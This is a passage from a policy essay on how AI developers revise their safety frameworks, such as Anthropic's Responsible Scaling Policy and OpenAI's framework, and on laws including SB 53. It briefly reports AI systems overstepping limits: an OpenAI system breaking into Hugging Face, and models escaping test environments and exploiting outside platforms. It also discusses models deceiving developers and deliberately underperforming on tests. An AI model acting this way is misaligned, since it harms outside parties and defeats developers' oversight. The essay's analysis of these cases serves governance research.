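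OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework and left it to its other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a similar hazard to its own framework, models that could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale. OpenAI's change resembles a meat plant moving a control out of its HACCP plan. OpenAI may still deal with persuasion, but no longer under the rules that could hold up a release.

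Clarifying a rule can also make it easier to pass. If a threshold has two possible meanings and the developer picks the one that fewer models would cross, the test is weaker than people who relied on the other meaning had thought. Anthropic did this in its clarifications of both April and July 2026.

### Rules that changed after a miss

When Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its policy, it reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted four shortfalls. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and it had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without amending the policy first. Some of its tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. The policy also required tests to show that the model was far enough below the threshold to allow for a sixfold scale-up, and in one field Anthropic had not designed its tests to do this.

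The new version extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, dropped the sixfold buffer, and stopped naming specific tests. This resembles the earlier factory example, in which the plan required operators to have ten minutes to prevent an overflow, a trial showed they had only eight, and the next plan required seven. Anthropic made the changes because it had found that a three-month cycle led staff to run tests often instead of improving them, and that nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence. It responded to the elicitation problem by tracking the gaps, which should make its tests harder. It also judged that none of the shortfalls had posed more than minimal risk.

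Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of checking it against tests named in advance. This can be stricter because the company bears the burden of proof, but it gives the company more room to choose its evidence after seeing the results.

Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that Anthropic's third level of safeguards, ASL-3, had to protect its models against. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic first put ASL-3 into force that same month, so it loosened the requirement just before having to meet it. Anthropic explained that the main danger from weapons-capable models came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to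 that danger. This argument is plausible for biological weapons, but it would be easier to trust if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

### What version 3.0 dropped and kept

Before February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had crossed a threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. If Anthropic could not provide them in time, it had committed to pausing development and deployment.

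That commitment had always had an exception. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened this to cover any rival that had crossed or was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to tell the United States government why regulation was needed. Williams and Freund point out that this made all the company's commitments conditional in principle, though many readers thought the promise to pause was binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

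Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it begins with weaker safeguards and will add the rest if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The policy puts the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations on its own.

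The effect depends on the hazard. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections it already uses, including classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers. For models that could automate AI research, the recommendations call for security that could stop a state from stealing the model. Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious security projects, keep central records of its AI development and publish what it finds. It could do all of this without reaching the recommended level of security.

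Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model as capable as its own, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. The framework leaves the decision to Anthropic in the most likely case, where several companies have similarly capable models and at least one is careless.

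### The price of declaring a threshold crossed

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that one company cannot control the total risk. If it stopped development while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company also found its thresholds harder to apply than expected. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but no one could tell whether they had crossed it. It considered defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

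Williams and Freund report that incentives were another reason. Under the old framework, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could force the company into expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Coglianese and Lazer describe the same problem among factory managers when the law would have required them to act on whatever their own study found. If the only consequence is a report, the company has much less to lose by making an honest declaration.

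But a milder consequence also protects people less. Suppose a developer would declare four of every ten real crossings if declaring one meant a pause, and nine of every ten if it meant only a report. The second rule is safer only if a report, and whatever follows from it, prevents more than 4/9 (about 44%) as much harm as a pause does. Anthropic's argument shows that the first rule might produce too few declarations, but not that the second would prevent enough harm.

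Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but that people could easily get the impression it had bound itself not to.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version but became more positive as they studied it. They think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a commitment that the company would not keep. They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its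 safety goals or a board vote before it deploys its most capable models. None of these would have slowed the company much, so their absence weakens the argument from competition.

### A threshold that kept moving

Version 3.0 loosened the policy most clearly on AI research. Under version 2.2, a model crossed the first research threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have had to publish an explanation of how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

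On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and the assessment was more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. To cross the remaining threshold, a model had to be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

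This looks like drift, since Anthropic removed a test just as its models were about to fail it. However, the company did not use its uncertainty to avoid the work. It had promised a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the day of the announcement. The change therefore mainly weakened Anthropic's obligations for later models.

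Readers then asked what it meant to double the rate of progress. In April Anthropic specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities and not the productivity of researchers. This is harder to reach, because researchers who get twice as much done do not necessarily make progress twice as fast. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of the arithmetic. If computing power and better algorithms each contribute a threefold improvement a year, the baseline is a ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate means two years' worth in one year, or

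9 × 9 = 81.

The July version added a comparison with the past. Progress must now be twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace Anthropic has seen without such help. Suppose a shortage of chips would have cut the yearly improvement from ninefold to threefold, which is half as much progress on a logarithmic scale, but AI systems doing research bring it back to ninefold. AI has doubled the pace, but the threshold is not crossed because ninefold is no faster than before. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace is not that. This is a reasonable definition of the danger, but the test would miss a company that had come to depend on AI for half its progress.

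Anthropic also revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May. The February wording covered a model that could significantly help an expert-backed team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The current wording lowers the damage to a level comparable to COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to reach, but it requires the model to be able to replace a world-leading specialist rather than significantly help a team, which makes it harder to reach. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 against the new wording in June. Assessing the model under the February wording as well would have shown whether the revision changed the result.

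### 1.97 is not 2

In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

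METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. On the scale in Anthropic's example, that would be a 76-fold improvement instead of an 81-fold one, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

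In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read the same evidence differently, concluding from METR's findings and the framework's text that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the private evidence.

Then, on 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the declaration on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, Anthropic had said in a system card that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the framework covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes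 or expects.

Declaring early was the cautious choice, because a trend shows up in test results only after the research behind it is finished. It also fits the claim that companies declare more honestly when the consequences are milder. But one declaration cannot confirm that claim, especially since the models had improved a great deal since February and a company selling shares has its own legal reasons to disclose a risk.

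### What the new reports revealed

Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. They cover some models it uses only internally. In them, Anthropic must assess the overall risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must get an outside review if a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public report has been cut so heavily that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, has also been able to require an outside review.

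METR reviewed the first report anyway. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

The second report, in August, disclosed that Anthropic had left its bioweapon classifiers off for eleven months in conversations with contractors, 133 million exchanges in all (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic kept these protections in version 3.0, so comparing the texts of the two versions would not have revealed the gap. As a result of the gap, Anthropic lowered its February verdict on the risk from known weapons. It also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

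The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the Risk Reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he admitted he had been wrong, because Anthropic was revealing a lot of alarming information it did not have to disclose. A company that only wanted to look safe would probably not have published that information. Mowshowitz's approval assumes that Anthropic is not withholding the most alarming information.

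Outside reviewers can check that only in part. When METR reviewed another section of the August report in October, Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. The following month, METR had much fuller access and could disclose that redactions had been made. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing the evidence that was removed.

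Version 3.4 also changed access within Anthropic, which now has to show the complete report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Everyone else with clearance gets a version with few redactions. This protects secrets, but it also means fewer people could notice if the public report were misleading.

### A second framework for the law

In December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to cover its legal obligations. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and Anthropic states there that it will address legal duties elsewhere if they go further than the policy or differ from it.

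The voluntary policy and the compliance framework cover different hazards. Version 3.0 of the policy removed nuclear and radiological weapons and references to hacking, which Anthropic had been studying but never made a formal category. The framework covers all of these, plus chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and loss of control. It also describes how Anthropic sorts models into tiers of risk, protects them from theft and responds to safety incidents.

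The voluntary policy goes further on other points, with recommendations for the industry, promises that depend on competitors, and outside reviews of Risk Reports. Because the two documents differ, a reader who follows only the voluntary policy could think that Anthropic had stopped assessing a hazard that the other document still covers. A company could also keep its voluntary policy demanding while loosening the one a regulator can enforce. An outsider has to compare every version of both documents to judge whether a developer's test has become easier.

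### GPT-5.3-Codex: reading instead of revising

A developer can also change its test without changing the wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it had, as a precaution, classified as high in hacking ability. At that level, OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misalignment, in which the model deceives its developer or works against it.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. It argued that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53, which makes such frameworks binding.

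OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone towards a goal for a long time. OpenAI had no definitive test for this, so it relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, and concluded that the model lacked such autonomy. It was confident that it had complied with the law and planned to clarify the wording.

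OpenAI's reading makes some sense. A model that can break into a computer but loses track of its task after an hour is less able to act against its developer than one that can plan for weeks. OpenAI also disclosed its reading in the model's system card, which made the complaint possible.

However, the second condition makes the test easier to pass. Suppose that a test for hacking ability and a test for autonomy each catch 90% of the models that have the ability. If the errors are independent, a rule that requires a positive result on both catches only

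0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

of the models that have both abilities. The false pass rate rises from 10% to 19%. Here the second test was also the weaker one. OpenAI's framework listed long-range autonomy among the abilities it was still researching, not among those for which it had set a threshold.

OpenAI may have drafted the framework badly from the start rather than changed its mind about what the text meant. An internal note from 2025 explaining the intended meaning would support OpenAI's account. Without one, outsiders know only that the company explained the ambiguity when it released a model, and that the explanation allowed the release. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by amending the text before the release.

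### Evidence against drift

Developers have also made choices that cost them money. When the evidence was unclear, OpenAI and Anthropic gave GPT-5.3-Codex and Mythos 5 the more dangerous classification, which they would not have done if they were only looking for the easiest way to pass.

OpenAI went further. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model fell short in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. This is the most direct evidence that a leading AI company's self-written test can stop a product. But it is a single decision, which doesn't show how OpenAI will treat the next model, and it concerned the model's behaviour rather than the kind of dangerous ability that most thresholds cover. If a successor passes, outsiders will need to know whether the model improved or the standard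 changed.

Anthropic then paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nine months earlier the company had dropped its promise to pause, and its framework did not automatically require this pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still opposes a halt to development, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, but he wants the industry to slow down and proposes laws that would limit its speed.

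The pause shows that a weaker written commitment does not always lead to weaker conduct. Anthropic may even have found it easier to decide to pause because nobody could say it was required to. But because the pause was voluntary, Anthropic can also end it when it chooses, and the framework sets no condition that it must meet first.

Since 2023, Anthropic has loosened its written commitments for future models, mainly by weakening what it must do when a model crosses a threshold and by relaxing the threshold for AI research. Its policy still includes safeguards against known biological weapons, though the company failed to apply them everywhere. OpenAI has given itself more room to respond to rivals, while Google DeepMind has mostly added hazards to its framework. This record doesn't establish the false pass rate, because nobody has run the old and new tests on the same models and compared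 the results with an independent judgement of which models were dangerous.

### Rules for changing the rules

Anthropic already follows some good practices. It keeps old versions online and lists its changes. Its board must approve a revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. For most smaller updates, it has published a marked-up copy showing every altered word. It has not published one for versions 2.0 and 3.0, where readers needed it most.

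A marked-up copy shows what changed in the text but not which models the change affects. Developers could show this by assessing their newest model under both the old and the new wording. If this had been required in February, Anthropic would have had to report whether Opus 4.6 met the threshold the company was removing. If the two results are the same, the revision has made no difference yet. If they differ, the company should have to explain why the old result was wrong.

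Anthropic may publish a revision on the day it takes effect. A stricter rule can start at once, but a looser one should wait for perhaps 90 days and should not apply to any model that the developer has already begun to test. With that delay, version 2.2 could not have relaxed the security standard in the month the standard first applied. A developer would also have to keep a mistaken rule for three months, but it could ask an outside reviewer to approve an exception and publish the reasons.

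When wording is unclear, the stricter reading should hold until the developer publishes an amendment. Under this rule, before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI would have had to apply the misalignment safeguards to it or change the text. Developers should also keep a dated public list of the readings they adopt, because the choice of reading can determine the outcome just as an amendment can.

Finally, a developer should record each missed commitment beside the change that followed it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* does this for the company's safety goals, keeping the original wording, target date and outcome of each former goal. One goal was to build an internal method that found ways around the biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic set the goal in February 2026 with a target of January 2027 and recorded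 it as complete on 6 October. In the policy itself, Anthropic promises to try not to make these goals less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them, but it has made no such promise about its thresholds.

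## Making developer frameworks binding: what the law fixes and what it leaves open

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made it illegal for an AI developer to ignore its own safety framework, which had previously been only a promise. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The European Union regulates many of the same companies through its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with part of the Act.

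### Who decides what

The three state laws apply in full to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. In California, the framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the procedure for updating the framework, according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*.

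The state laws fix the broad hazards. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Anthropic dropped nuclear weapons from its voluntary policy, but a developer would therefore find it hard to drop them from the framework these laws require.

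| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Law names three kinds | Same three | Same three | Code names four, developer looks for others |
| Thresholds | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Tests | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, within general requirements |
| Revisions | Developer, which publishes its reasons within 30 days | Same | Same | Developer, which notifies the EU's AI Office |
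| Outside checks | Developer describes how it uses them | Same | Yearly audit from 2028 by a firm the developer hires | Outside evaluators in most cases, chosen by the developer |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that sign the code set their own criteria for acceptable risk and then decide whether to go ahead. The fine in the table is for breaking the AI Act, since companies may comply with the Act without signing the code. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, for example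 by demanding access to a model or recalling it.

New York came closest to regulating results. The legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) has no such prohibition. The amendment also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But New York gives a new state office the power to write rules, which could include further reporting duties.

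### Bound to a document one may rewrite

Suppose a developer's framework forbids the release of any model that solves 20% or more of the tasks in a hacking test, and its new model solves 25%. The developer violates SB 53 if it releases the model anyway, but it can release the model lawfully if it first raises the limit to 30%.

The developer must then publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The model could be on sale for weeks before anyone outside the company sees the new limit. The report that accompanies a new model might reveal the change sooner, because it must summarise the developer's risk assessment. No official has to accept the justification, and the statute sets no standard for a good one. If the framework is worded loosely enough, the developer may not need to amend it, as OpenAI's reading of its own framework in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

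SB 53 is more useful against a developer that keeps its framework unchanged but stops following it. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance or punish safety staff who report a violation, and it must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. These provisions do much less to stop a developer from gradually weakening the framework itself, and they do nothing about a threshold that was too lenient from the start.

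Making a framework binding can also discourage precise promises. A developer that promises to stop at a test result of 20% can be fined for releasing a model at 25%, but one that promises to "weigh the results carefully" is very hard to catch breaking its promise. New York requires developers to describe their methods "in detail", which should help a little. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have gone further by requiring developers to describe their testing procedures, state how far outsiders could reproduce the results, and disclose how long outside testers had with a model and under what limits. The final law dropped these requirements. Comparing frameworks from before and after January 2026 would show whether developers have become vaguer.

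### What a violation costs

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so if a violation has a 50% chance of being detected, the expected fine is at most $500,000. The smallest company the law fully covers earns about $1.4 million a day, so the expected fine is less than nine hours of its revenue.

A company can keep selling its older models while a release is delayed, so suppose the delay costs it 10% of its revenue while it lasts. The table compares the cost of a 30-day delay with the largest expected fine for a single violation, again assuming a 50% chance of detection.

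| | Company earning $500 million a year | Company earning $20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a 30-day delay | $4.1 million | $164 million |
| Expected fine in California | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Expected fine for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Expected fine at 3% of revenue | $7.5 million | $300 million |

Only a fine that grows with revenue exceeds the cost of the delay in this example. A court could find that one release broke the law several times, but the larger company would need to commit more than 300 violations before California's expected fines matched what it gained. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the expected fine would have been $50 million.

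These figures leave out the customers, staff and investors a company might lose if a court found it had ignored its own safety rules. They also leave out sales that a delay only postpones. Developers have held back models without facing a fine, so they have other reasons to comply. But the fine adds little to those reasons, and a developer can avoid it entirely by amending its framework first.

### The audit that California dropped

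SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, returned with the narrower SB 53, and in July 2025 an Assembly committee added a requirement that developers hire an auditor every year to check that they followed their own protocols. The requirement would not have started until 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow (*SB 53*, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). By September, legislators had changed the bill to address opponents' concerns (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), and the law they passed does not require audits.

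*SB 813* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) later suggested a reason why California's audit bills kept failing. It quotes a letter in which business groups called the field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent", with no common procedures or professional rules for auditors. Their complaint was reasonable, but the field is unlikely to develop either without customers.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of these developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits begin in January 2028. Under the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the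 developer may forbid copying and restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Under the same arrangement in Gujarat, auditors left most violations unreported. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which includes following its own framework. A developer that sets a 50% limit on its hacking test and stays within it can therefore get a clean report, even if a model that scores 30% would be dangerous.

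California took a different route in 2026 and started with the auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. SB 813 creates a commission to write the standards that auditors apply. Under the July version of SB 813, the commission would start by July 2027 with seven members, including people from industry, universities and civil society. It would write two kinds of standard for AI systems. A minimum compliance standard would cover what state law already requires, which for a large AI developer includes following its own framework. An advanced safety standard would cover whether the remaining risk is appropriate for the system's purpose and the harm it could do.

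An auditor applying the advanced standard could therefore conclude that the developer's pass mark is too lax. But the sponsors described the standards as voluntary, and the bill created no liability solely for failing to meet them. California will have registered auditors and standards for them to apply before it has a law requiring developers to hire them.

The federal government has set a much earlier date. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that, according to a White House statement on 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month. This carries out an accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. The commitments are voluntary, and the minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for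 hiring auditors.

### The break-in that did not count

In July 2026 an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. SB 53 did not cover the intrusion.

The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, and four kinds of event qualify. The first is someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) in a way that leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The third is loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

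A break-in at another company that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion falls outside the first three. It falls under the fourth only if the model also deceived its developer. The July 2025 draft's wider definition also counted loss of control that damaged someone's money or property. New York and Illinois adopted the narrower definition, so their shorter 72-hour deadline would not have helped.

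The omission matters because a small intrusion can reveal an error in a developer's test. If the developer had judged that a model could not break into outside systems, or that its safeguards would stop it, a break-in is evidence against that judgement. Bank supervisors use a day of unexpected losses in the same way, and American chemical plants must consider past incidents that could have been catastrophic. A rule that requires reports only for incidents with 50 or more casualties misses most of this information.

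*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the governor's office, refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

### Who should set the pass mark

Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived parts of the vetoed bill, including its "kill switch" (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting report came out on 18 November. It mainly recommends that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers. It also calls for wider incident reporting, state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and independent testing throughout a model's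 training, development and use.

These are recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Others want the state to learn more first. *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues for starting with transparency. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the dilemma behind this view. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the claims. The report treats the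 law as a first step and calls for California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to get better information on serious incidents.

Disclosure helps a government that doesn't yet know what a good test looks like, because it can compare the tests that several developers have designed. But when each developer chooses its own tasks, tools and number of tries, their scores can't be compared. Ten years of such reports might show that every model passed without showing how many dangerous models a test would let through. For disclosure to show that, at least part of the test has to be the same for every developer.

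Coglianese and Crum's case for a flexible "leash" over fixed barriers is persuasive for AI in general. It is weaker for a single dangerous ability in the few most capable models, because the state can measure such an ability, for example by giving every developer's model the same hacking tasks and counting how many each solves. That count is more closely related to the eventual harm than a plan is, though it doesn't measure the harm itself.

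Two other proposals would let developers keep writing their own frameworks but have outsiders judge whether they are good enough. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act. Under the bill, a federal centre would license auditors, and large developers would have to engage one twice a year. Unlike the auditor in Illinois, this auditor would also assess whether the framework is adequate. SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict, so the bill could replace parts of it if enacted.

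The same month, Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators should publish reviews of developers' risk reports and say whether they agree with the conclusions. It suggested that governments could arrange pooled funding, which would remove one source of pressure on evaluators, though developers would still choose their evaluators. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants mandatory outside tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He would let the government block unsafe models, much as the FAA can ground aircraft. The FAA had that power over the 737 MAX, but it delegated the final approval of MCAS to Boeing.

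### A rule for one threshold

A legislature could combine several of these ideas and try them on one ability first. The sample rule below covers models that can break into defended computer networks without human help. Its numbers are illustrative.

1. *State minimum.* A state commission keeps a confidential collection of simulated networks. For each test it draws 200 at random, and the model gets ten tries at each. A model that breaks into 29 or more has reached the threshold. A developer may set a stricter limit for itself but not a looser one.
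2. *Advance registration.* At least 30 days before the first run, the developer files the model version, the tools and computing power it will use, any tests of its own and the safeguards it will apply if the model reaches the threshold. It tests a version that it has not trained to refuse, and it records every run, including those it abandons.
3. *Assigned auditor.* The commission draws an auditor by lot from the state registry, excluding any that has worked for the developer in the past two years. A levy on all large developers pays a fixed fee. A second auditor repeats a fifth of the tasks. Both report to the commission, and they may criticise the test as well as the developer.
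4. *Consequence.* If a model reaches the threshold, the developer may not release it or use it widely inside the company until the auditor confirms that the registered safeguards work.
5. *Controlled revision.* The developer may tighten its framework at once. A looser version takes effect 90 days after publication and does not apply to any model already registered. The developer must publish its newest model's results under both versions. Until an amendment settles an unclear passage, the stricter reading applies.
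6. *Reopening.* If a model breaks into an outside system without permission, the developer reports it within 72 hours, whether or not anyone is hurt, and the commission orders a new test.
7. *Penalty.* A developer that releases a model in breach of the rule pays three times what it earned from the model during the breach.

The first item works like the output floor for banks, since the developer keeps its own test but gains nothing by making it easier than the state's. The limit of 29 comes from a decision to treat a true success rate of 20% as dangerous. If the tasks are independent, a model at exactly 20% would stay below the limit less than 2% of the time, and a model at 10% about 97% of the time. With only 50 tasks, the strict rule in the earlier example passed a model at 10% just 43% of the time. The longer test is therefore much fairer to safe models, though one at 15% would still pass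 only about 39% of the time.

The rule bases the size of the fine on the chance of detection. If the state catches half of all breaches, a fine of twice what a developer earns from a breach would only cancel the gain, so the rule sets the fine at three times those earnings. The levy has a precedent in New York and Illinois, which already charge large developers a share of the cost of running their laws.

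Suppose a model breaks into 31 networks. Under SB 53, its developer could raise its own limit and release the model the same day. Under the sample rule, the developer must apply its registered safeguards and satisfy the auditor. If the developer believes five of the networks were faulty, it can show the commission why. The commission would then replace those networks for every developer, and the model would have to attempt the replacements.

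### Do officials know enough?

The California Chamber of Commerce objected to SB 813, arguing that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to set standards for AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. It said established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists to do this. The committee took the point seriously and suggested adding staff or creating working groups to draft standards for the commission to adopt.

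The sample rule requires less, because it covers one ability. Much of the officials' work would be clerical. They would check that a plan arrived before the first run, draw an auditor's name and confirm that the 90-day wait for a looser framework has passed. The hard parts are building realistic networks and deciding what success rate is dangerous. The commission would need people who break into networks for a living to do this work, and it would compete with AI companies to hire them.

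The pool of policy specialists seems small too. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge but make it harder to find an auditor with no ties to the developer. If there are only three or four qualified auditors, the two-year exclusion might leave nobody to draw.

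The commission could test its auditors by giving them models it has secretly told to underperform. If the auditors catch 16 of 20, the estimated false pass rate for such models is 20%. With only 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%, so the commission would need many more trials before relying on the figure.

A more serious danger is that officials set the minimum too low. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, sellers choose exactly the minimum standard that the regulator sets. Developers that now use a stricter limit might likewise loosen it to match the state's and point to an official pass. The controlled revision rule would slow this down and make it public but would not prevent it. If the commission has little confidence in its limit, it would do better to publish scores from the common test for a year before enforcing one, which those who favor starting with transparency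 could also accept.

### Will the rule be out of date in a year?

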